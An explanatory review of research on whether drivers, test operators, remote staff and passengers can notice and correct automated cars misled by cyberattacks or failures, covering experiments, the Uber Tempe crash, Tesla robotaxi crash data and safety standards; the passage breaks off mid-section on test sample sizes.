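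Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025), in *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, propose guiding the driver's eyes to the hazard. Their display would track where the driver is looking and show a series of markers leading from there to the hazard, past other things the driver should check. They have not yet built a prototype or tested it with drivers. The idea also depends on the car detecting that there is something it cannot identify, so it would not help when the car fails without detecting any problem.

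### Why a misled car cannot simply warn its driver

A good warning would do most of the first two steps for the driver, but the car can give one only if it has some sign that it is wrong. The software in a misled car may assign full confidence to a false lane or distance. Checking that estimate against a picture built from the same data will only confirm it.

A warning therefore needs evidence that the attacker has not also falsified, such as data from a second type of sensor or a measurement of how the car is actually moving. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, for example, emergency braking handled distance faults far better when it had its own sensor.

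Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine three checks. The steering check compares the curve that the software planned with the curve that the car is driving. The proximity check estimates how soon the car will hit something. The sensor check looks for readings from the car's laser scanner that differ from its normal pattern. Each check gives a risk from 0 to 1, and the framework combines them as follows:

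risk score = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × steering) × (1 − 0.4 × proximity) × (1 − 0.3 × sensor)

Suppose the steering risk is 0.9, the proximity risk 0.2 and the sensor risk 0.1. The score is 1 − 0.73 × 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.35. When the score is above 0.3, the framework blends a protective action into the car's commands, such as limiting the steering, adding some braking or capping the speed. A person can still override it. Neither the steering check nor the sensor check can trigger a protective action alone, because with these weights a maximum risk of 1 gives a score of exactly 0.3.

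The three checks still work under some attacks but not others. The steering check can detect a command altered on its way to the wheels, but not a false lane, because a car that has misread the lane plans the wrong curve and then follows it accurately. The proximity check relies on a distance that may itself be false.

Wasif and colleagues tested the framework in a driving simulator against two kinds of attack. One made the car's steering or speed deviate from the software's commands, and the other made the car detect an obstacle that was not there. They compared the framework with several other methods, including HAIM-DRL, which also learns from human interventions.

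| | New framework | HAIM-DRL |
|---|---|---|
| Altered steering or speed: runs with an accident | 34% | 65% |
| Altered steering or speed: runs with a human takeover | 37% | 74% |
| False obstacle: runs with an accident | 11% | 20% |
| False obstacle: runs with a human takeover | 3% | 17% |

These are large improvements, but at least some of the figures need clarification. For HAIM-DRL with altered steering or speed, the paper reports that 65 percent of runs had an accident and that 62 percent reached their destination without one. These add up to 127 percent, so the two figures cannot describe the same runs.

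The researchers removed each check in turn, apparently in driving without attacks. The success rate fell from 85 to 67 percent without the proximity check, but only to 83 percent without the sensor check. The sensor check might matter much more during an attack, but this comparison cannot show that.

Wasif and colleagues also used the framework with a second simulator, but the published results from it cover only ordinary driving. They report no experiment with a group of drivers and leave further study of transparency and workload to future work. Their results are evidence that a car can contain some attacks by itself and need fewer takeovers, but they don't show whether the same risk score would help a person notice an error sooner.

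### What ten minutes of training changes

Training mostly helps drivers decide to act. In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divided 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 into four equal groups. One group had about ten minutes of training on attacks and how to respond, one received warnings in the car, one had both and one had neither.

After an ordinary first drive, everyone went through three attacks in the same order. First they heard false sirens. Next, a beep sounded and two false warning lights came on. In the last drive, the car repeatedly made sudden lane changes by itself. About 5 seconds into each attack, the warning groups received a spoken message and an image on the dashboard. For the lane changes, the message was to slow down and prepare to pull over.

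Trained drivers had about 6.6 times the odds of pulling over compared with drivers who had no help (95 percent interval roughly 1.8 to 24). Drivers with both training and warnings had about 52 times the odds (roughly 6 to 475). If 30 percent of drivers without help pulled over, these odds would mean that 74 percent of trained drivers and 96 percent of drivers with both training and warnings did so. Warnings alone had no significant effect on pulling over, although people looked at them whenever they appeared.

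The intervals are wide because each group had only eight people. They may still be too narrow, since the analysis seems to treat each person's three drives as independent.

Pulling over is also a lenient measure of success for a course that teaches people how to respond to attacks. Trained drivers were more likely to pull over in all three attacks, including the one that only lit up the dashboard. Nobody had a drive without an attack after the training, so the study could not measure how often trained drivers would stop unnecessarily.

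The results are less informative about correcting a swerve. A warning after 5 seconds is too late to keep a car in its lane on either of Mole and colleagues' bends, though it may help the driver decide what to do next. During the lane changes, five of eight drivers in each trained group made large steering movements, compared with seven of eight with no help and all eight with warnings only. Training may have made people steer more calmly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

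In the road test where an attack disrupted a vehicle's instruments, drivers who had been given a simple procedure reacted faster than those who had only been told that an attack was possible. People seem to decide faster when they already know what to do.

Few car owners will take such a course. UNECE requires carmakers to provide free, clear information about what a system can and cannot do, but notes that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read and understand it.

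### Steering together

The design of the steering can help with the last step. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the same wheel at the same time. The driver feels the automation's steering as a force on the wheel and can go along with it or push against it. The alternative is traded control, where only one of them steers at a time.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two with 24 people aged 23 to 36. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and could steer with a wheel that could push back, but they had no pedals. The simulated car drove at a constant 50 km/h on a two-lane road and repeatedly overtook slower traffic while other vehicles approached.

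Everyone did four drives with each type of steering. Once in every drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision. Under traded control, even a light force on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually returned about a second after the driver stopped applying force. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary.

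| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 shorter |
| Strongest steering force by the driver | 0.57 lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 more |

Four other measures, including how smoothly the car moved, showed no clear difference.

The gain in reaction time is probably exaggerated, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two modes. With shared control, they counted the response as starting when the driver's force opposed the car's, but a hand resting on the wheel may resist a turn before the driver has noticed anything wrong. With traded control, they counted it as starting when the driver gained control. Time to collision does not have this problem, and its smaller improvement is a better guide to safety.

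Participants also knew that the car might cause a collision, and it headed toward one on every automated drive. Shared control might help a surprised driver more, because the moving wheel would draw attention to the error. But the wheel might also push an inattentive driver's hands in the wrong direction.

### Feeling in control and being in control

The experiment's main purpose was to study meaningful human control, a two-part standard from the ethics of automation. A system must respond to the reasons of the people who matter to its task, such as a driver's wish to leave room for a motorcyclist. Responsibility for the system's actions must also be traceable to at least one person.

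George and colleagues turned this into questions that drivers answered on a scale from 1 to 10 after each drive. They asked whether drivers had enough control, whether the driver and the car understood each other and worked towards the same goal, and whether drivers felt responsible. They then tested 15 predictions about how the answers would relate to what drivers did.

Only one of the 15 predictions held. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This result held even after a strict correction for testing that many predictions. But the car was following a recorded path and could not understand anyone, so drivers were judging how well the path and the steering forces suited them.

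Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to their performance. They felt more in control on drives where they reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. One explanation the researchers offer is that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. How responsible drivers felt was not clearly related to how often they took over or how far they departed from the car's path.

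Participants' written comments suggest why it is hard to predict how responsible drivers will feel. Some felt more responsible because they did not trust the car or knew they had to supervise it. Others felt less responsible when shared control pushed them into a move, or when traded control left them with nothing to do.

UN Regulation 171 leaves responsibility with the driver at all times. Under meaningful human control, the responsible person must also have the ability and authority to affect the outcome. A driver whose car can leave its lane in 1.6 seconds has the authority to correct it but may not be able to do so in time.

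Automated steering that takes less force to override is easier to correct but also easier to switch off by accident, as seems to have happened in many of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Shared control reduces that risk because a small correction does not switch anything off. Under UNECE rules, overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons of force at the wheel. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, this is a turning force of about 9.5 newton-metres, nearly 50 times the threshold in the traded control experiment.

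### False alarms, annoyance and too much trust

Attacks are rare, so a warning meant only for attacks would nearly always be false. Suppose one car in 10,000 is attacked each year, and a monitor that catches every attack also gives each driver one false warning a year. There would then be 10,000 false warnings for every real one, and most drivers would learn to ignore them. A warning that the car is leaving its lane, whatever the cause, would be right much more often, and the driver would correct the car the same way.

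More alerts can also lead to worse decisions. In a small trial by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, people did better when beeps sounded only in difficult situations than when they sounded every time. Shleibik and colleagues cite research that found visually striking alerts can even slow people's reactions.

Annoyance is harder to assess because the experiments on displays, training and shared steering were too short to show how people would respond to these aids after months of use. A driver tired of reminders may rest a hand on the wheel or glance up briefly just to stop them, and the monitoring system would then record the driver as attentive.

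Too much trust may be the greater danger with displays. In *From Awareness to Intent*, showing the planned path raised trust substantially but did not clearly improve takeovers, and the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had high trust. Boxes around detected objects seem a better choice on this evidence, since they improved awareness without significantly raising trust. But a driver who sees correct boxes for months may start checking the boxes instead of the road, and would then miss a pedestrian without a box.

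## What can test operators, remote staff and passengers correct?

A test operator who is watching the road can correct an automated car about as quickly as any other driver. Remote staff mostly help cars that have already stopped or sent a request for advice, so they can do little about an error that develops quickly. Passengers in the newest robotaxis may see the car make an error but have no steering wheel or brake pedal to correct it.

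| Role | What the person sees | Controls | How soon the person could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test operator in the driver's seat | The road | Steering wheel and pedals | Within a few seconds, if watching |
| Remote adviser | What the car transmits | None, only advice to the car | After the car asks |
| Remote driver | What the car transmits | Steering, accelerator and brakes, over a network | After taking control, usually of a stopped car |
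| Passenger in a car without driving controls | The road and a trip screen | At most a way to call for help | Only as fast as the car or its staff respond |

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video from a camera that faced the operator.

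The operator was alone in the car. Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and step in to avoid a collision. The operator could have taken control immediately by steering, braking or accelerating.

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards the centre console |
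| 5.6 s | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle outside its path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency but held back its brakes for a second | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
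| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | Gave up control | Began to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The failure was silent for more than four seconds. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also could not predict that someone would deliberately cross away from a crosswalk.

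Uber designed the one-second pause to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. An alert at that point would have left the operator only 1.2 seconds, barely longer than the practised drivers in Mole and colleagues' study took to respond to a sharp steering error.

An operator who was watching the road would have had more time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, with the woman in plain view under streetlights. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment. It estimates that the driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding, depending on whether the driver would have seen her before leaving the bend.

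The 1.9-second limit is slightly too strict. It seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. At the deceleration the police measured, the car would have stopped in about 22 metres. That leaves 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds of driving, before the driver had to brake. A driver with the 2.5-second delay in Chen and colleagues' simulations would have stopped only just before the point of impact.

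Braking even later might still have saved her. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its standard automatic emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber had switched this system off during automated driving, partly because Uber's own radars used the same frequencies.

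The operator was not watching because a television show was streaming on her phone. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road.

The operator had completed a three-week course that included practice with pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, so lack of training does not explain her inattention. But the car usually drove without needing her to intervene, and people watch less carefully when little happens. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak safeguards against such complacency as a contributing factor.

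Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The number who broke the policy may well have been higher.

Until autumn 2017, Uber also put a second person in each car to take notes. It then had the operator take the notes on a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB argues that the second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the operator to watch the road. Uber brought back the second person when it resumed testing nine months after the crash. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its cars to 25 mph. At that speed, a car takes 6.6 seconds to cover the same 74 metres.

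An attentive operator can still make a bad correction. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human monitor in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). In two later crashes, the monitor was behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A monitor on the passenger side has a similar view of the road but cannot reach the pedals.

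*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's descriptions of 17 crashes, all with a monitor on board. In eight, another road user hit the Tesla, usually while it was standing still, and the monitor could probably have done little. In two, a remote Tesla employee was driving.

The other seven happened while the automation was driving. The car reversed into a pole at 1 mph and into a kerb at 2 mph, clipped a parked tow truck and a trailer hitch with its mirror, and drove into a metal chain. It also punctured a tyre on uneven pavement before touching a kerb, and hit a dog that ran into a junction.

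Several of these happened slowly enough for a monitor to react, but the error may have been hard to see. A person in the front of the car cannot easily judge whether a mirror will clear a truck by a few centimetres. It is unclear from the descriptions whether the monitor noticed the problem or tried to intervene.

Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis with monitors crashed about once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, an average driver would have had about four minor collisions in 800,000 miles. The comparison may be unfair to the robotaxis, since an ordinary driver might never report touching a kerb at 2 mph. But it gives no sign that monitors made the cars safer than ordinary drivers.

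Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post based on NHTSA's crash data. The change was gradual, and some cars still had monitors in March. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them by August.

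Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without them up to September 2026. The cars without monitors had covered nearly 2 million miles, or about one crash every 80,000 miles. This rate is lower than Fortune's figure for cars with monitors, but it doesn't show that the monitors were useless or harmful, because Tesla had months to improve its software in between and presumably removed monitors first where it expected the cars to do well. As with private cars under driver assistance, crash reports also leave out every error that a person corrected in time.

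### Advising a car and driving it

Remote staff can assist a car or drive it. In remote assistance, a person advises the car, for example on how to get past an obstruction, but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes.

Waymo relies mainly on remote assistance. The company said about 70 assistance agents are on duty at any time in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Only a separate US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle.

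A Senate hearing in February 2026 made Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines widely known (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Senator Edward Markey had written to seven companies the day before the hearing to ask about their remote staff. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) reported large differences in operators' qualifications, response times and locations, and criticised the companies for disclosing so little.

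Seventy agents may be plenty on a normal day but too few when many cars need help at once. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, 300 cars need advice at the same time, and each request takes an agent one minute. The last 20 cars would wait four minutes for an agent. If those cars are stopped, they would block traffic but might not endanger anyone.

A moving car with a wrong idea of the road is a different problem. The time before advice can help is roughly:

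time until the car asks + wait for an agent + time to understand and answer + time for the manoeuvre

If a car doesn't detect its own error, it doesn't request help, so the remote agent's response time makes no difference. This is the case when a misled car estimates a false lane position with high confidence.

Even when a car detects an emergency, there may be little time left to respond, as the Tempe crash shows. Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. If it could have requested remote advice at that moment, an agent would have had 1.2 seconds to receive the request, understand the scene and reply.

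A company could instead have remote staff watch every car continuously, rather than wait for requests. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that Tesla has 1,000 robotaxis, so giving each car its own watcher would take 1,000 people at a time. They would have the same trouble staying alert as an operator in the car, and they would see the video late. At 45 mph, a car travels 10 metres during a half-second delay.

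### When the remote driver makes the error

Remote driving lets a person control the car, but in most of the documented crashes the car had already stopped when the remote driver took over. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward and its safety monitor asked for support. The remote driver accelerated, turned left across the street, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver took over a stopped car and drove it into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston.

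Motorhead has since counted five. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over, and the report on the fifth gives no reason. In those four, the remote drivers made an error of their own while trying to get a stuck car moving, not while rescuing it from a dangerous manoeuvre.

In the first two crashes, the monitor in the car did not prevent the collision. The monitors may have assumed that the remote driver could see the obstacle, much as drivers on the Swedish test track assumed that the car would brake. Tesla's descriptions don't include what either monitor did.

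Tesla has not published how often its remote drivers take over without incident, so five crashes do not show that remote driving is especially dangerous. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but those companies may rarely or never have used it.

It can also be hard to tell from crash data who was driving. Tesla reported all five crashes with its automation "verified engaged", but in two of them a person was controlling the car remotely, which only the written description shows. Anyone counting crashes from the standard fields alone would blame the automation for those two human errors.

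### Passengers without a steering wheel

Passengers in a Level 4 car have no duty to correct it, and some cannot. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). It also lacks mirrors and brake pedals (NOTUS, 2026, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*). Cybercabs had eight crashes in about two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

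Passengers may still notice errors. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. An attentive passenger could notice this from the signs outside and might have time to act, but a Cybercab passenger has no brake pedal.

### How occupants respond to an attack alert

Ban and Jeon studied people in a simulated Level 4 car that still had pedals. A third of the 45 participants, who were aged 20 to 35, had no task, a third typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a spoken word game. After nearly two minutes of automated driving at 55 mph, a message about an apparent attack or its effects appeared on the central screen with a beep, and participants responded by pressing a pedal.

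| Task during the ride | Average response time | Situation awareness score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.79 s | 84 |
| Typing | 4.57 s | 29 |
| Typing and word game | 4.62 s | 30 |

At 55 mph, the car travels 93 metres in 3.79 seconds and 114 metres in 4.62 seconds. The difference between the groups is less certain than the paper suggests, because the analysis treats 270 responses as independent when 45 people gave six each. The fall in situation awareness is much larger. People who had been typing knew far less about the road around them, so they would have been poorly prepared to steer.

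The severity of the attack made no significant difference to response time. Three of the messages concerned safety, such as a false speed reading that led the car to ask the driver to slow down, and three did not, such as a notice of a 45-minute delay. But participants had to respond to every message with the same pedal press and saw all six in a row, so they had little reason to judge how serious each one was before responding. The result does not show that people would react equally fast to a false arrival time and a swerve.

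Everyone pressed the pedal, but the car drove normally throughout, and a press could mean acknowledging a message or restarting the screen as well as braking. Ban and Jeon therefore measured how quickly people respond to an alert, not whether they can correct a wrong manoeuvre.

### What an attack does to passengers' trust

Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, put 50 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi. Each person took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes through a virtual copy of Coventry, and the order of the rides varied. One ride was normal. In the "passive attack" ride, the car changed its route without telling the passenger. In the "active attack" ride, the tablet froze and displayed a demand for payment to continue the trip.

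After each ride, participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Normal ride | Silent route change | Payment demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks, a silent change of route and an open demand for money, made every rating significantly worse. Trust and perceived risk did not differ significantly between the two. The loss of trust after the route change suggests that many passengers noticed the wrong route, although the study does not report how many did or whether they suspected an attack.

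These are passengers' attitudes, and rating a ride as unsafe does not correct an error or make the ride safer. Lower trust also may not make passengers act faster in a car they cannot steer.

Passengers have a better chance of correcting slow errors, such as a wrong route, because they may have minutes to call for help. The tablet in Alam and colleagues' simulator had an SOS function for this purpose, but the published results come only from the questionnaires. They do not include how many passengers pressed it or how long passengers took to decide that something was wrong.

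## How should attack research count human correction?

Attack research should report how much harm a misled car would do with several kinds of driver, because the result can range from near-certain harm to almost none depending on the driver. Few studies do this. Many measure only errors in the car's software, and others test the whole car with nobody at the wheel. Chen and colleagues included a driver, but mostly assumed one fixed reaction time.

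### An error in the software may never reach the road

The software in an automated car works in stages. One part detects objects in each camera image, another tracks them from image to image, and others plan a path and operate the controls. Researchers can test the detection stage alone by counting how often it misses a stop sign in recorded images. Or they can let the misled car drive, usually in a simulator, and see whether it runs the sign. *AD²* (2026) describes this as closed-loop evaluation, because each of the car's decisions affects what happens next. In open-loop evaluation, the software only processes recordings, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next.

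The two kinds of test can produce opposite results. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined five attacks that make detection software miss stop signs. On average the software missed the altered sign about 45 percent of the time, and in the worst case 71 percent. The researchers then simulated a car with the same miss rates approaching a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and it never passed the stop line.

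The car had always registered the sign before it needed to brake, since the tracking software remembers an object that detection briefly loses. If detection missed 45 percent of images at random, it would miss ten in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. (Real misses tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide.)

The 71 percent miss rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because the same average for the unaltered sign, calculated from the detection rates in the paper, is 66 percent. Both figures average over nine distance ranges, and at the furthest, 40 to 45 metres, the software couldn't detect the unaltered sign either.

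A car that passes a closed-loop test has withstood only the attacks in that test, and other attacks may still succeed. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks, the share of closed-loop runs in which the car violated the stop sign rose by around 70 percent (presumably percentage points, since it started at zero).

Reviewers have complained about this gap for years. *SoK* (2022), a review of 63 papers on attacks and defences, found that only 16, or 25 percent, tested the effect on the whole car. The figure was 7 percent for camera-based object detection, the most studied target, while the review cites 100 percent for attack research on drones. Part of the reason is that a suitable research car can cost $250,000. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a more recent review of 121 papers, repeats the warning that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm from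 the whole system.

### Whole cars with nobody at the wheel

Studies that do test the whole car usually leave out the driver. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched for papers in which an attack made an entire vehicle fail. They found 21 among 9,748 search results, most of which were irrelevant. They classified these papers by 12 categories, including the type of vehicle, the attacker's knowledge and the outcome, such as a crash, a lost path or an ignored sign. No category records what a driver did or could have done.

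By design, the taxonomy also does not distinguish between levels of automation. It can therefore list "crash" as the outcome of an attack on a car whose driver must watch the road and of an attack on a driverless car, even though a person has more chance to prevent the crash in the first case.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues diagram how an error spreads, using three kinds of node: the attack, errors in the car's components, and physical consequences such as a collision. A driver would fit naturally just before the collision, as a condition that determines whether a wrong manoeuvre ends in harm, but their scheme has no node type for such a condition.

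Leaving out the driver is the right choice when nobody is supposed to be driving. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, and gave the cars false perceptions in 9,661 of them. The other 8,695 runs had no false perceptions, so the researchers could subtract the collisions that would have happened anyway. They also measured how close the cars came to other vehicles. One type of error significantly reduced that distance without significantly raising the odds of a collision, so a count of crashes alone would have missed its effect.

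Attack experiments on real hardware can still leave out the driver. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small research cars moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. They measured how far the steering deviated and how much the attack slowed the computer. Those measurements could help engineers detect attacks, but the cars were too small to carry anyone who might have noticed the deviation.

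Chen and colleagues compare their work with six earlier studies of attacks and faults. Only one of the six included driver intervention, so their simulated driver was an advance.

### Where the 2.5 seconds comes from

Chen and colleagues call 2.5 seconds an average reaction time, citing a California handbook for commercial drivers, a National Safety Council guide and earlier attack papers. The same figure has been standard in American road design for decades, but there it was deliberately set above the average.

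Road designers use the 2.5-second reaction time to work out how far ahead a driver must be able to see. Where a road goes over a crest, for example, the driver must see far enough to react to an obstacle and stop. *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), the manual of AASHTO, the association of US state highway officials, says the reaction time should be long enough for nearly all drivers under most conditions. In the first study it mentions, 2.5 seconds was enough for about 90 percent of drivers. The federal highway agency, FHWA, also places 2.5 seconds above the 90th percentile.

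Corada's *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* describes the research behind the 2.5-second figure. Johansson and Rumar timed 321 drivers who expected to brake. They took 0.66 seconds on average, and about 10 percent took 1.5 seconds or longer. When drivers did not expect to brake, they took about a second more. Adding that second to the 1.5 gives 2.5 seconds.

Road designers are being cautious when they assume that a driver reacts slowly, because the assumption gives everyone a longer view of the road, but the same assumption in attack research makes an attack look more dangerous. According to *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, people who met an unexpected object took about 1.1 seconds on average to brake, and 95 percent of responses came within 2.0 seconds. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds is slower than nearly all of them.

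In other situations, 2.5 seconds is too short. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) warns against treating it as "a fixed human attribute". The guidelines give 1.6 seconds for an obstacle in clear view and 5 seconds or more for one that is hard to see, such as an unlit object at night. The 1994 manual called 2.5 seconds inadequate for the most complex conditions. Designers use a separate, longer allowance for those conditions. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019) allows as much as 14.0 to 14.5 seconds for a change of speed, path or direction on an urban road, including the manoeuvre itself.

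The definition also fits silent failures poorly. In the 1994 manual, reaction time starts when the driver recognises that something is in the road and ends when the driver brakes. A driver supervising automation may use most of the time budget before recognising anything. The road-design figure also describes people who are already driving and so have no reason to wait and see whether the car will act.

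### One error, four drivers

If an error has a time budget of 2 seconds, a driver with a fixed 2.5-second reaction time always fails to correct it, whereas Mole and colleagues' model of practised laboratory drivers predicts success about 99 percent of the time. Surprise may add roughly one second to the practised drivers' responses, and with that delay nearly all of them would fail.

| Driver | Errors corrected, 2-second budget | Errors corrected, 5-second budget |
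|---|---|---|
| No driver | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed reaction of 2.5 seconds | 0% | 100% |
| Practised laboratory drivers | About 99% | More than 99% |
| The same drivers, one second slower | About 4% | About 84% |

These rough calculations count a correction as successful if the driver takes over with at least half a second to spare, the limit that Mole and colleagues used. For the last two rows, response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the time budget, which gives close to the failure rate they predict for a 2-second budget. Surprise might also make response times more varied. If it doubled the standard deviation, the slower drivers would correct about 18 percent of the 2-second errors, still far below 99 percent.

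If reaction time is fixed, either every driver corrects a given error in time or none does, as the second row shows. Chen and colleagues' success rates fall between 0 and 100 percent because the simulated situations and runs differed, while the driver's delay stayed the same. Their reruns with delays from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds show how much the results depend on that delay, but each rerun gives every driver the same reaction time.

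Someone could use published numbers to argue that the 2-second error is dangerous (second row) or to dismiss it (third row). A study therefore needs to report results for a range of drivers, including one who never responds, and explain which of them best matches the car in question.

### How safety standards rate the driver

Car engineers already account for drivers' ability to prevent harm when they use ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles. The standard covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well people could avoid the harm. The last rating is called controllability and has four classes.

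| Class | Description | Share of people who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The share includes other road users as well as drivers, since a pedestrian may be able to step out of the way.

The three ratings together determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the system, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. For a potentially fatal malfunction in a common driving situation, a C3 rating leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. A manufacturer that overestimates drivers' ability to control a malfunction may therefore end up building weaker safeguards into the car.

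The obstacle on the Swedish test track would fall into C3, because only 55 of 76 drivers (72 percent) avoided it. If 90 percent of drivers could avoid it, a result that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. A car that cannot detect an obstacle may be working as designed, in which case a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies instead. The comparison still shows how far supervised driving can fall short of the 90 percent threshold.

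Attacks come under a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity engineering. Engineers using it rate how much damage an attack could do and how feasible the attack is, then combine the two into a level of risk. For safety, the damage rating draws on ISO 26262. An example table in ISO/SAE 21434 converts the ISO 26262 severity classes directly into ratings from negligible to severe, with no column for controllability.

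An engineer who wants to account for the driver's ability to correct the error must then do so inside the damage rating, where others may not see it. One engineer might rate an attack that causes a lane departure at 60 mph as severe because it can kill, while another might rate the same attack as moderate because the driver would probably steer back. Their ratings may differ only because they count the same evidence about drivers in different places. Stating controllability separately, with the evidence for it, would avoid this.

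### How many drivers a test needs

Controllability sounds easy to measure, but small experiments can't establish high success rates. Suppose the true share of drivers who can correct an error is *p*. The chance that *n* drivers picked at random all succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance that all succeed = *p*ⁿ

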